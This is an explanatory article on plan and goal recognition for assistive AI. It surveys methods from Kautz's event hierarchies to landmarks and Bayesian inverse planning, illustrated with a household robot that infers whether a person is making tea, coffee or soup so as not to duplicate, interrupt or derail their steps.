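# Recognising a person's ongoing plan so that an AI assistant does not disrupt it

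## Plans, goals and the three ways to disrupt them

Plan recognition is the task of working out what someone is trying to achieve, and by what steps, from what they have done so far. It is a branch of artificial intelligence with roots in the psychology of how people understand each other's actions. Kaminka's *Agent-Centered Plan and Goal Recognition* lists tutoring software, computer security, video surveillance and human-robot interaction among its uses. An assistant that shares a room, a codebase or a vehicle with a person particularly needs plan recognition because it works on the same objects as the person, often at the same time, so its help can easily get in the way. For example, a robot might clear the worktop of things the cook was about to use, or a coding assistant might rewrite a function that a programmer has half finished.

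Suppose a person walks into a kitchen wanting tea, coffee or instant soup. For all three, the person has to fill the kettle and boil the water. Tea and coffee go in a mug, and soup goes in a bowl. A household robot in the kitchen has two jobs: helping the person and keeping the room tidy. It sees the person filling the kettle. It can't yet tell which of the three the person wants, but it can tell that the water needs to be boiled. If the robot empties the kettle and puts it away, it disrupts all three plans. If it locks the only mug in a running dishwasher, it disrupts the plans for tea and coffee but not the one for soup.

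### Actions, goals and plans

An *action* changes the state of the world. Its *preconditions* are what must be true before it can work, and its *effects* are what it makes true. Boiling the kettle requires water in it and produces hot water; pouring requires hot water and something to pour it into. A *goal* is a condition the person wants to bring about, such as a mug of tea on the table, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal.

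*A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition* (Freedman and Zilberstein, 2019) defines a planning problem as a triple (D, I, G). D is the domain, meaning the possible states of the world and the actions that lead from one to another; I is the initial state; and G is the set of conditions that count as success. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ in which each action is possible in the state the earlier ones produce, and the final state satisfies G. The cost of the plan is the sum of its actions' costs, or n if the actions carry no costs.

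For tea, one such sequence is to fill the kettle, boil it, take a mug, put in a tea bag and pour. But the person could also take the mug first, or while the water heats, because only some of the order matters. Goldman, Geib and Miller built their model around this freedom in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, a 1999 conference paper. At any moment, a person has a set of *pending* actions, the ones whose predecessors are complete. The person picks one and carries it out, which removes it from the set and adds any action whose predecessors are now complete. When the tea-maker enters the kitchen, filling the kettle and taking a mug are both pending, but boiling is not. Boiling joins the set once the kettle is full.

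### The recognition problem

Plan recognition starts from a person's actions and looks for the goal or plan behind them, whereas planning starts from a goal and looks for actions. This is why Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, calls recognition the inverse problem of plan synthesis. Freedman and Zilberstein define recognition by what the observer knows, a sequence of observations, and a list of hypotheses. Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021), in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, use nearly the same three elements for goal recognition, where the observer's knowledge is a model of how the environment behaves.

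In the kitchen, the robot's knowledge is its model of kettles, mugs and bowls. This may be a plan library, which stores the usual ways of making each thing, or a planning domain, from which a computer can work out those ways. The hypotheses are the candidate goals of tea, coffee and soup. An *observation* is an action or a change of state that the robot has detected, and its only one so far is that the kettle was filled. The output can be a single goal, a list of the goals still possible, a probability for each goal, or a plan with its remaining steps.

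Any of the inputs can be faulty. A robot may be facing the other way when the person takes the mug down, or a sensor may report something that never happened. The list of candidate goals is a harder problem. Kaminka points out that methods that compute plans from a domain still tend to assume that the observer knows the person's possible goals in advance. They therefore have trouble when a person pursues two goals at once or has a goal that is not on the list. If a robot's list contains only making tea, coffee and soup, it will interpret filling a kettle for a hot-water bottle as part of making one of those.

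Kautz deliberately accepted a strong form of this limit. He confined his theory to settings where a designer can write down every way of achieving a goal beforehand, because letting the recogniser invent new plans would have enlarged the search enormously. This restriction suits stereotyped behaviour better than idiosyncratic behaviour. He also noticed that people's actions can include details that no plan known to the recogniser explains. For example, a plan to buy food implies a trip to some supermarket, but not that the person will choose the A&P on Franklin Street or walk there. A recogniser may therefore have to leave some of what it observes unexplained, such as the colour of the mug a person takes, which may have nothing to do with their plan.

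### Naming the action, the goal or the plan

The term "plan recognition" has at one time or another covered at least three different problems, according to Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), in *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a conference tutorial. They separate them by what goes in and what comes out:

| Task | Input | Output | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | Noisy sensor readings over time | A label for each stretch of behaviour | "Filling the kettle" |
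| Goal recognition | An ordered sequence of actions | A goal, perhaps with a probability | "Tea" |
| Plan recognition | An ordered sequence of actions | A structure of steps done and steps to come, usually with the goal | "Tea: kettle full; boiling, mug, tea bag and pouring to come" |

Many papers also use the term "intent recognition". Mirsky and colleagues advise against it because "intent" means different things to different people. Some philosophers use the word for a commitment to carrying out a plan. Others use it for a belief that certain actions will bring about a desired state and that one will take those actions. Soldiers use it for whatever the senior officer wanted to happen.

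The borders between the tasks depend on the level of description. In an example from the 2021 review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, going to the bakery is an action for someone whose goal is to get bread, but a goal for someone who is just leaving the house. Getting bread is in turn one action towards having lunch. Likewise, "boil the kettle" can be the person's goal or only a step towards it, and a designer has to choose which level of description is useful.

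To avoid disrupting a person's plan, an assistant needs to know more than the person's goal. Goldman and colleagues illustrate their model with a space station operator who wants more electrical power. The operator can get it by opening panel 1 and starting a generator, or by opening panel 2 and shutting off two experiments. An assistant that has correctly inferred the goal still can't tell whether closing panel 2 would be harmless or seriously disruptive. It also needs to know which method the operator has chosen and how far along the operator is. According to the review, goal recognition may be better where speed matters and the details of the plan don't, but avoiding disruption depends mostly on those details.

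An assistant can also know much of the remaining plan before it knows the goal. After the person fills the kettle, the robot can't tell whether they are making tea, coffee or soup, but it can already leave the kettle where it is. To avoid disrupting the plan, it helps to predict the remaining steps and the conditions and objects they need, which often overlap between the candidate goals.

### Origins of the field

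Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978) gave the field its name and its first definition in *The plan recognition problem*. Their recogniser takes a sequence of actions, infers the actor's goal and organises the actions into a structure of goals and subgoals. They meant their system, BELIEVER, as a psychological theory of how people understand what another person is doing, and they confined it to one actor at a time. In a second line of work, on language, Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982) argued in *Beyond question answering* that people who question a computer expect it to respond to goals and plans they have not stated, so the system has to recognise the plan and then plan a helpful reply. Perrault and Allen (1980) tested such a program in the role of information clerk at a railway station in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*. They observed that Schmidt's group had assumed no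 interaction between the observer and the observed, whereas interaction is central to the work of a clerk or a kitchen robot.

### What the person does about the observer

Kautz credits Cohen, Perrault and Allen with distinguishing *keyhole* from *intended* recognition. In keyhole recognition, the person is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it. In intended recognition, the person acts so that the observer will understand, as Perrault and Allen's speakers routinely do. For example, someone who asks "Is the salt near you?" at dinner expects the listener to work out that they want it passed. Later work added *adversarial* recognition, in which the person tries to hide their aim or mislead the observer.

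Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, studied the adversarial case, using the example of a computer intruder who can act unseen. Their method infers unseen actions from evidence the intruder can't easily hide. If a system administrator finds the event logs deleted, somebody must have deleted them. If the intruder breaks in, they must have scouted the system first, because the plan library puts scouting before the break-in. Both inferences are just as useful for friendly purposes. A robot that returns to a room and finds the kettle full can conclude that the person filled it.

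The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) found that most methods assume the keyhole case, and specifically that the observed agent doesn't know about the observer. This assumption fits a shared kitchen only loosely, because people who live with a robot know it is there. They may hold up the soup packet for the camera, which makes their plan easier to recognise. They may also stand and wait because they expect the robot to bring the mug, which can make an active plan look abandoned. Someone wrapping a birthday present may not want anyone in the house, including the robot, to work out what they are doing.

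### Duplicating, interrupting and derailing

An assistant *duplicates* when it carries out a step that the person has already taken or is about to take. Perrault and Allen describe a customer who asks a shop clerk where the steaks are, and the clerk replies by asking how many the customer wants. The clerk has correctly inferred the goal and decided to fetch the steaks. Perrault and Allen note that this might happen even if the customer had meant to get them. Sometimes duplication only wastes effort, but it does damage when the effects add up, as when the person and the assistant both salt the same soup.

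To avoid disrupting a plan, the assistant has to know which steps are complete and which are pending. Its own actions make this harder. If the assistant has filled the kettle, the person won't fill it, and the recogniser must not count that missing step as evidence that the person has given up on tea. Goldman and colleagues knew of no earlier recogniser that could properly handle an observer that infers a plan, takes a step for the person and then keeps watching. They followed the computer scientist Judea Pearl in treating the assistant's actions as interventions, which are changes made from outside the person's own sequence of choices.

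*Interrupting* takes the person's attention away from what they are doing. A cook who is counting spoonfuls of flour answers a question, loses count and has to start again, even though no object has moved and no step has been repeated. *Calm Agent* (2026), a position paper on how people deal with software agents, argues that a person's main work and their dealings with an agent draw on the same limited attention. Even useful messages therefore take some attention away from the work.

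Staying silent has drawbacks too. In *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), a blind participant searched for a stain on a blanket, once with a human assistant watching through a remote camera and once with a voice agent. The human helped partly by speaking up unprompted when something relevant came into view, which the voice agent did not manage. Yet each unprompted remark also redirected the search and settled what the participant should attend to next. The study compares two short episodes, so it shows how this effect comes about but can't show how common or disruptive it is. The assistant needs to estimate how occupied the person is, because a question is less disruptive while the kettle heats than while the person is pouring boiling water.

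An assistant *derails* a plan when it removes something that a later step depends on. For example, a person assembling a shelf lays out four screws, and a helper sweeps them into a tin with two hundred others. The person may not find out until several steps later, when they need the screws. *Watching and Acting Together* (Levine and Williams, 2018) describes a kitchen example in which Alice takes either a mug for coffee or a glass for juice, while her robot fetches either coffee grounds or juice. If the robot brings juice, Alice can't make coffee. The robot avoids this by linking each step to the conditions that later steps rely on. When Alice takes the mug, it infers that she will make coffee and need grounds, so it fetches them. This inference depends on Alice being rational and not knowingly making choices that conflict, and it would fail if she wanted juice in a mug.

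A plan can depend on time. Alice must have her food and drink ready within seven minutes, and making both coffee and a toasted bagel takes longer than that. A robot that got in her way for a few minutes could leave her without enough time to make part of her breakfast, even if it took nothing from her. To avoid derailing a plan, an assistant therefore needs to know what later steps require and by when, which neither a record of finished steps nor a measure of attention provides.

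The same decision can lead to any of the three disruptions. Suppose the person has filled the kettle and there is a clean mug on the counter. If the robot fetches another mug for tea, it may duplicate a step. If it asks what the person is making, it interrupts. If it puts the mug away, it derails the plan if the person wanted tea or coffee, but is just tidying if they wanted soup.

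## Ruling out plans that do not fit: symbolic recognition

A symbolic recogniser divides candidate plans into those that fit the observations and those that don't. It doesn't assign probabilities to the plans that fit, so it outputs a list that may contain one goal, several or none. If the recogniser uses a library of plans that people have written, a plan fits if it is in the library and explains what the person did. A recogniser that uses a planning domain computes the plans itself, so it needs another rule for deciding which of them a person might follow.

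### Explaining everything with the fewest plans

Kautz and James Allen published a library-based theory in 1986, and Kautz set it out in full in 1991. Their library is an *event hierarchy*. Some of its links join an action to a more general one (making spaghetti is a way of making noodles), and others join a step to a plan that contains it (making noodles is part of making a pasta dish). The plans at the top, such as preparing a meal or washing the dishes, serve no larger plan in the hierarchy.

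Kautz's smallest example is a hierarchy with four top-level plans: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, and robbery involves getting a gun and going to a bank. An observer who sees someone get a gun cannot deduce anything about the person's plan from the hierarchy alone, because it lists the steps of each plan but not every reason for getting a gun. Kautz therefore assumes that the hierarchy is complete, so that every action belongs to some plan in it. Under that assumption, the person must be hunting or robbing a bank.

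If the person next goes to a bank, they could be hunting and also cashing a cheque, but a robbery alone would explain both actions. Kautz's rule is to assume as few top-level plans as the observations allow, so the observer concludes that this is a robbery. With this rule, the observer can easily mistake a hunter who stops for cash on the way for a robber. Even if the hunter then reaches the woods, robbery is still possible under the rule, because a robbery followed by a hike takes two plans, the same number as hunting and cashing a cheque.

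When a plan is half finished, the recogniser concludes whatever all the simplest explanations have in common. In Kautz's cooking example, an observer sees a cook making noodles. Only pasta dishes use noodles, so the cook will have to boil water, whatever the sauce. If the observer also knows that the cook can't make Alfredo sauce, perhaps because there is no cream, the noodles must be spaghetti. Marinara sauce alone could be for spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara, but if the cook is also making noodles, only spaghetti marinara remains.

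The difficulty is deciding which actions belong together. In the worst case, the number of ways to group n observed actions grows as 2ⁿ, which is about a million for 20 actions. Kautz suggests assuming that each new action continues the most recently active plan that it fits, so that the number grows only linearly with n. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, later symbolic recognisers could also handle missed observations and people who switch back and forth between plans.

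Kautz's theory assumes that people don't make mistakes or change their minds, although he acknowledged that they often do. He proposed adding a top-level plan called Error, which can contain any single action. But this weakens the predictions. A single plan is enough to explain why the person fills the kettle, and that plan could now be tea, coffee, soup or Error. An error has no further steps, so the robot can no longer conclude that the water needs to boil.

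### Parsing actions like a sentence

A plan library is much like a grammar. A grammar's rules expand a sentence into phrases and phrases into words, and a parser works backwards from the words to the rules that could have produced them. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) uses this similarity to find the higher-level tasks that explain a sequence of actions. In the kitchen, one rule could expand "make tea" into heating water, preparing the mug and pouring, and another could expand "heat water" into filling the kettle and switching it on.

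Once the robot has seen both kettle actions, it can combine them into "heat water" and attach that to "make tea", while "prepare the mug" stays unexpanded. In *SLIM* (2017), a plan is complete only when every branch ends in a basic action, so a half-finished plan is a tree with some branches still unexpanded. Those branches are the robot's prediction of what the person has yet to do, and they can leave out how the person will do it. For example, the robot can expect the person to need a mug before it has any evidence about how they will prepare it.

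Several unfinished trees often fit the same actions. *Sequential Plan Recognition* (2017) gives the example of a student who has mixed solutions A and B in a flask. The student may be combining solutions in pairs or mixing all four together, and no parser can determine which from that one action.

The steps of a plan have a looser order than the words of a sentence, and an observer may miss some steps. Ramírez and Geffner (2016), in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, deal with both problems. Each of their rules covers every order that its constraints permit, and their recogniser can fill in what it didn't observe. When given sentences, it accepted "Jack my cookie", which lacks a verb, but rejected "the boy under the hill with my cookie ran", and took less than half a second over each.

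A plain grammar contains no information about the state of the kitchen, so it would predict that the person will boil the kettle even if the kettle were broken. A *hierarchical task network* (HTN) also breaks tasks into subtasks, but it gives each basic action preconditions and effects, so a recogniser can rule out a method that the current state makes impossible.

*Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2018) turns HTN recognition into a problem that an ordinary HTN planner can solve. According to *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026), the method adds a new task at the top of the network, with one way of carrying it out for each candidate goal, and changes the actions so that any valid plan must contain the observed ones in order. The planner's solution then gives a goal and a full plan for it, including the steps still to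 come. A planner that returns only one plan finds only one goal that fits, so the recogniser has to run it once per candidate to find them all. Höller and colleagues report that existing planners could handle thousands of possible goals and missed observations.

Parsing can also be used to recognise plans. In *Parsing-Based Recognition of Hierarchical Plans Using the Grammar Constraint*, Pantůčková, Ondrčková and Barták treat the actions so far as the start of a plan and look for the task that the plan would accomplish. *Hierarchical Task Recognition and Planning in Smart Homes* describes an HTN recogniser for helping older adults. It works out what someone is trying to do and which steps should come next, checks whether those steps are feasible, and allows for steps that the sensors missed.

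### Keeping the goals that have an efficient plan

In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) removed the need for a plan library. Their recogniser takes a planning domain, an initial state and a list of candidate goals. It keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains all the observed actions in the order they occurred. The reasoning is that a perfectly rational person would follow only an optimal plan.

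In one example, a person starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. An observer sees them move from A to B and later from F to G. At least one shortest route to I includes both moves, as does at least one to K, but no shortest route to C does. The recogniser therefore rules out C and keeps I and K.

To run this test with a planner, Ramírez and Geffner turn each observation into an extra goal. Only the observed action can achieve that extra goal, and only after the observations before it. The planner then solves two problems for each candidate G: reaching G alone, and reaching G together with the set O of extra goals. The candidate survives if

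c\*(G) = c\*(G and O),

where c\* is the cost of the cheapest plan. In other words, including the observed actions must cost nothing extra. In a second example, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", and an observer has seen three moves. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 moves. Including the three observed moves lengthens the plans for "year" and "yeast" but not the one for "tray", so only "tray" remains.

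The test can narrow the list quickly. In the block problems, the recogniser began with about 20 candidate words. After it had seen a tenth of the actions, or roughly one move, about 10 were left on average. At the halfway point, about two were left. But every observed action in these experiments came from an optimal plan, so the results don't show what happens when a person is less than perfectly efficient.

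One wasted step can eliminate the true goal. Suppose that making tea takes five steps: fill the kettle, switch it on, take a mug, add a tea bag and pour. Making soup also takes five, with a bowl and a packet in place of the mug and tea bag. A person who wants tea fills the kettle and then absent-mindedly takes down a bowl. The shortest tea plan that includes taking the bowl has six steps, so the recogniser discards tea and, for the same reason, coffee. It keeps soup, which still takes five. When the person notices the mistake and takes a mug, the shortest soup plan also grows to six steps, so the recogniser discards soup too and has no goals left.

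Ramírez and Geffner also built two faster, approximate versions that don't require a plan to explain every observed action. These build one plan per candidate, fit in as many of the observed actions as they can, and keep the candidates whose plans account for the most. A candidate can therefore be kept even if its plan leaves the bowl unexplained. Ramírez and Geffner relaxed the requirement because a goal that explains all but one of the observations should rank above a goal that explains none.

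The approximations are also much faster. In the block problems, the exact test took between 20 and 24 minutes on average, depending on how much of the plan the recogniser had seen. A version based on a fast planner took between 8 and 25 seconds. Another version, which uses only a rough estimate of each plan and does no search, took less than half a second. Its list overlapped with the exact list by 74 to 94 per cent.

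The exact method still treats a goal that requires one extra step the same as one that requires fifty. Ramírez and Geffner pointed out that the number of extra steps could be used to weight the goals, and in 2010 they turned these weights into probabilities.

### Counting landmarks

A landmark is a fact or action that occurs in every plan for a goal, so a recogniser can use it as evidence for the goal without computing full plans. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) describes a program that first extracts landmarks for each candidate goal. To check whether a fact is a landmark, the program removes every action that could bring it about and tests whether the goal is still reachable in a simplified problem where no action undoes anything. Finding every landmark is as hard as planning, so the program finds a subset, and it needs to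 do so only once.

The recogniser then works out the share of each goal's landmarks that the person has reached. It keeps the goal with the highest share, along with any other goal whose share is within a chosen tolerance of it. In the kitchen, suppose the person has filled the kettle, switched it on and picked up a tea bag:

| Goal | Landmarks reached | Landmarks still to come | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
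| Tea | Kettle full, kettle on, tea bag in hand | Mug on the counter, hot water on the tea | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Coffee | Kettle full, kettle on | Coffee in hand, mug on the counter, hot water on the coffee | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Soup | Kettle full, kettle on | Packet in hand, bowl on the counter, hot water on the soup | 2/5 = 0.4 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, a goal needs a share of at least 0.5, so only tea remains. With a tolerance of 0.2, the cut-off is 0.4 and all three goals remain. A low tolerance gives an early answer but risks ruling out the true goal, while a high one keeps the true goal but may leave the robot having learned very little.

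Pereira and colleagues also tried giving more weight to landmarks that few goals share. A landmark that belongs to one goal counts 1, one that belongs to two counts ½, and so on. The full kettle and the switched-on kettle each count ⅓ because all three goals share them, while the tea bag counts 1. Tea then scores about 0.53, coffee 0.21 and soup 0.18, so tea is the only goal kept, even with a tolerance of 0.2.

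Missed observations do limited harm. If the robot sees the person switch on the kettle but didn't see them fill it, it can count both landmarks, because the kettle has to be full first. Wasted steps do less harm than under the optimal-plan test. If the person takes down a bowl by mistake after switching on the kettle, soup has 3 of 5 landmarks, and tea and coffee have 2 each. With a tolerance of 0.1, the recogniser wrongly keeps only soup. But once the person has taken a mug and a tea bag, tea has 4 landmarks and the others have 3, so the recogniser switches to tea.

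The count can also reflect how the room was arranged before the person acted. In one of Pereira and colleagues' examples, the candidate words are RED, BED and SAD, and the observer sees someone lift block E off block A and put it on block D. RED scores 6 out of 10, BED 5 out of 10 and SAD 5 out of 11. RED and BED both need E on D, and the two moves achieve the same three landmarks for each. RED scores higher than BED only because more of its other landmarks were true at the start. If a clean mug is already on the counter, tea and coffee each have one landmark achieved before the person does anything.

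Pereira and colleagues proved that the correct goal always scores highest, possibly in a tie, but the proof assumes that the observer has seen every action in the plan without error, and by then it is too late for the assistant to help. The proof also excludes lists of candidate goals in which one goal is part of another. If "boiled water" were a candidate alongside tea, with a full kettle and a switched-on kettle as its two landmarks, it would score 1.0 while tea was still at 0.6.

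The result can also depend on which of several good plans the person follows. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, generated five plans for building the same tower of blocks and randomly hid half the actions in each. The landmark recogniser identified the right tower in only one of the five. All five plans pass through the same landmarks, but which landmarks remain visible depends on the plan and on which actions are hidden.

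The main advantage of landmarks is speed. Across 15 planning domains, Pereira and colleagues' recogniser always took less than a second. On the same problems, the fastest version of Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method took up to about 25 seconds, and their later probabilistic method took up to about 1,200 seconds. *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2016) had suggested using landmarks to shorten the list of possible goals before a slower method examines it. Later experiments confirmed that this saves a lot of time, although it sometimes removes the correct goal.

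Landmarks also partly predict what a person will do. Every remaining plan needs the landmarks not yet reached, so a robot that has concluded that someone is making tea should leave the mugs alone. The robot needs a planner or a plan library to predict the other steps and their full order.

### Writing the model and choosing a method

At *GAPRec 2011*, a workshop on goal, activity and plan recognition, many participants worried about the work of producing several plan libraries for tests. Existing libraries were often so closely tailored to their creators' research that others might not want to use them. A planning domain usually takes less work to write, because its writer describes each action once and the planner combines them. If the kitchen gets a microwave, someone maintaining a domain adds one action for heating water in it, while someone maintaining a library has to add the microwave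 to every plan that could use it, unless all those plans already share a "heat water" task.

But a domain also needs action costs that reflect what people prefer. Suppose the microwave lets the person make tea in four actions: take a mug, fill it at the tap, heat it and add a tea bag. If every action still costs 1, this becomes the only optimal way to make tea. The same goes for coffee and soup, so as soon as the person fills the kettle, the exact test eliminates all three. To prevent this, whoever writes the domain has to raise the cost of using the microwave or lower the cost of using the kettle.

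If the microwave is missing from the model, each method fails differently. A library recogniser finds no tea plan that contains the microwave, so it rejects tea or attributes the action to another plan, such as reheating dinner. The exact optimal-plan test can't use an action that the domain doesn't describe. A landmark recogniser may still get the goal right, because the mug and the tea bag achieve 2 of tea's 5 landmarks, 1 of coffee's and none of soup's. But it will wrongly predict that the person will fill the kettle, and a robot that filled it would be wasting effort.

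Libraries work better than the optimal-plan test when people follow settled routines that aren't efficient. Someone who always warms the teapot first would fail that test, but a library can include the warming. When Ramírez and Geffner translated libraries into planning problems, they set every action's cost to zero so that no plan in the library would be penalised for its length. They tried this with four libraries of football tactics. The planner took 0.2 seconds to find a plan containing a forward run and a kick, and 0.13 seconds to establish that none of the libraries could explain five kicks in a row.

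A library or an HTN is therefore the better choice for recipes, checklists and care routines, where there are few ways to do the task and the assistant needs to predict the next step. The optimal-plan test suits tasks such as walking through a building, where it is fair to assume that people act efficiently and efficiency is easy to measure. Landmark counting suits long lists of possible goals and assistants that need an answer within a second. When several goals still fit the person's actions, none of these methods can determine which is most likely. Kautz conceded that his theory was too weak for settings that require this.

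### Recognising a team's plan

When several people cook at the same time, the robot also has to work out who is working with whom. One person may be making noodles while another makes the sauce for the same dish, or they may be preparing separate meals. Three people can divide into groups in five ways, and six people in 203, and the robot still has to work out what each group is doing.

*Team Plan Recognition* (Rieffer-Champlin, 2023) reviews symbolic methods for this problem. Most of the library-based methods treat it as an *exact cover* problem. They divide the record of everyone's actions into pieces so that each piece matches one plan in the library, with no action left over or counted twice. Some libraries also mark the points where a team splits up to work on smaller tasks. All the library-based methods in the review work on a complete record of the activity, so they can explain it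 only after it ends.

Methods that use a planning domain can handle more varied situations, but two of the three in the review timed out more often on more complex tests, such as those with more people or more possible actions. The third, published by Argenta and Doyle in 2017, was the only recent method Rieffer-Champlin found that works while the team is still acting. It assigns people to goals, computes a plan for each group and revises its most promising assignments as new actions come in.

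## Weighing the plans that remain: probabilistic recognition

When tea and coffee both fit what a person has done, a probabilistic recogniser estimates how likely each is. It can keep an unlikely goal on the list without treating it as being as likely as the others, and change its estimates gradually as the person acts.

### Bayes' rule for goals

The estimates come from Bayes' rule. For a goal G and observations O,

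P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) × P(G′),

where the sum runs over every candidate goal G′. P(G) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the robot has seen anything. P(O | G) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a person with that goal would do what the robot saw. Multiplying the two gives each goal a score, and dividing by the total of the scores gives posteriors that sum to one.

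A household robot could get its priors by counting. If the person has filled the kettle 100 times and gone on to make tea 50 times, coffee 30 times and soup 20 times, the priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Researchers often give every goal the same prior instead, as Masters and Vered found in *What's the Context?* (2021), a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition.

Likelihoods are harder to estimate by counting, because most exact sequences of actions have never happened before, so the recogniser needs a model of how people with each goal behave.

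### Networks of plans and evidence

Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with a node for each statement that might be true, such as "the person is making tea" or "the person took a mug", and arrows from causes to effects. Each node has the probability of its statement given its direct causes. Their system uses rules and a store of general facts to build a network for the actions it has observed, then works out which plans are most probable.

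A network of every plan and object would be too large to evaluate. *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks*, a paper from the same period that went online in 2013, describes a program that builds only the parts it needs. Given the sentence "Jack went to the liquor-store", the program adds a node for a plan to buy liquor and evaluates the network. The plan isn't too improbable, so the program adds the rest of it and continues.

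An assistant should be careful about inferring a plan from the objects it sees. Charniak and Goldman, in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (written in 1989 and online since 2013), pointed out that people jump to conclusions more readily in stories. If a story mentions a teapot, someone will probably make tea, because authors mention things that matter. In a real kitchen, the teapot may always sit on the counter. Their network represents this difference with a single number, the prior probability that an object in view is the one the plan uses. For a robot, that number should be low for a teapot that is always there and much higher for a soup packet that the person holds up to the camera.

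Charniak and Goldman wanted to base their probabilities on statistics, but wrote that they had no idea how to collect them. In a planning domain, action costs can supply the likelihoods instead.

### Getting the likelihood from costs

Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 test kept a goal only if including the observed actions added no cost to the plan. Their 2010 paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, converts the added cost into a probability. For each candidate goal, they run an ordinary planner twice. The first run finds c₁, the lowest cost of a plan that includes the observations, and the second finds c₂, the lowest cost of a plan that does not. They add a marker to the domain that becomes true only when a plan has performed all the observed actions in order. The first run requires the marker to be true at the end, and the second requires it to be false.

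They assume that people prefer cheap plans, so that the probability of a plan is proportional to exp(−b × cost). The number b, which is positive, says how closely the person is assumed to follow cheap plans. They also let the cheapest plan on each side stand for all the others on that side. The person's plan either includes the observations or doesn't, so the two probabilities must sum to one:

P(O | G) = exp(−bc₁) / (exp(−bc₁) + exp(−bc₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(bD)), where D = c₁ − c₂.

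Suppose the person opens the left-hand cupboard. It holds the tea bags, and the only others are in the pantry, which takes two more actions to reach. There is a jar of coffee in this cupboard and another that is just as easy to reach. The soup packets are on the counter, so opening the cupboard and shutting it again would waste two actions. With b = 1 and the priors from the robot's counts:

| Goal | Cheapest plan with the cupboard | Cheapest plan without it | D | Likelihood | Prior | Score | Posterior |
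|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 7 | 9 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.440 | 0.72 |
| Coffee | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.24 |
| Soup | 9 | 7 | +2 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.04 |

The 2009 test would have discarded soup and kept tea and coffee without ranking them, because both have an optimal plan that uses the cupboard. The new formula gives tea a higher likelihood because someone making tea has a reason to open this cupboard, while someone making coffee could just as well have gone elsewhere. If every plan for a goal includes the observed action, the likelihood is 1. All three goals require filling the kettle, so observing that action leaves the priors unchanged.

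A smaller b assumes a less efficient person, so the same action tells the robot less:

| b | Tea | Coffee | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | less than 0.01 |

At b = 0, the robot's observations do not change its priors. At b = 5, it nearly rules out soup, much as the 2009 test did. The right value also depends on the units of cost. If the domain measured cost in seconds instead of actions, the same b would make the robot assume the person is far more efficient.

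Ramírez and Geffner give an example of a walker on a grid who wanders towards one of six goals. No optimal plan for any goal fits the whole path, so the 2009 test rejects all six. The new method changes its ranking as the walk goes on, and by the end it rates the true goal as much more likely than the others. After six steps, D is about 3.2 for goal A and 0.8 for goal C. With b = 1, these give likelihoods of 0.04 and 0.30, so A is much less likely than C but still possible.

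They also tested a kitchen in which the recogniser had to tell breakfast, lunch and dinner apart from the objects and appliances a person used. The observed actions came from plans that were not optimal. After seeing a tenth of the actions, the recogniser ranked the true meal top, sometimes in a tie, in 88 per cent of problems, and after half the actions it ranked it top in all of them. A fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds did equally well here, in about a second instead of one to eight minutes. It did much worse at recognising which word someone was spelling with blocks. With half the actions visible, it ranked the true word top only 54 per cent of the time. An optimal planner always ranked it top, but took about 24 minutes. Needlessly long plans give the wrong costs, and therefore the wrong value of D.

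Using one plan to represent all the others also causes errors. If there were equally convenient jars of coffee in four cupboards, a person making coffee would open the left-hand one about a quarter of the time, but D would still be 0 and the likelihood 0.5. The order of actions can cause a similar problem. Suppose the robot enters both of its observations, the kettle and then the cupboard. Someone making tea could just as easily open the cupboard first, and the formula counts that as a plan that does not match the observations. D for tea therefore rises from −2 to 0, and its posterior falls from 0.72 to 0.59, although the robot has no new evidence against tea.

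### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) reached a similar method from psychology in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. To explain how people guess each other's goals, they proposed that an observer imagines how a roughly rational person would plan for each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the person's actions.

Their model scores each action separately instead of comparing whole plans. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−b × the expected cost of reaching the goal if the person starts with that action). This is the *noisily rational* choice rule, also called softmax. If the person can reach the tea bags at a cost of 3 by going left or 5 by going right, then with b = 1 they go left with probability 0.88. The likelihood of a sequence of actions is the product of their probabilities. The rule can handle actions with uncertain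 results, but as Ramírez and Geffner noted, it requires the expected costs for every state and goal, and a complete record of the person's actions.

To test the model, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall had a gap. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants gave lower ratings to the goal that the gap led to most directly, presumably because a dot heading there would have taken the short cut.

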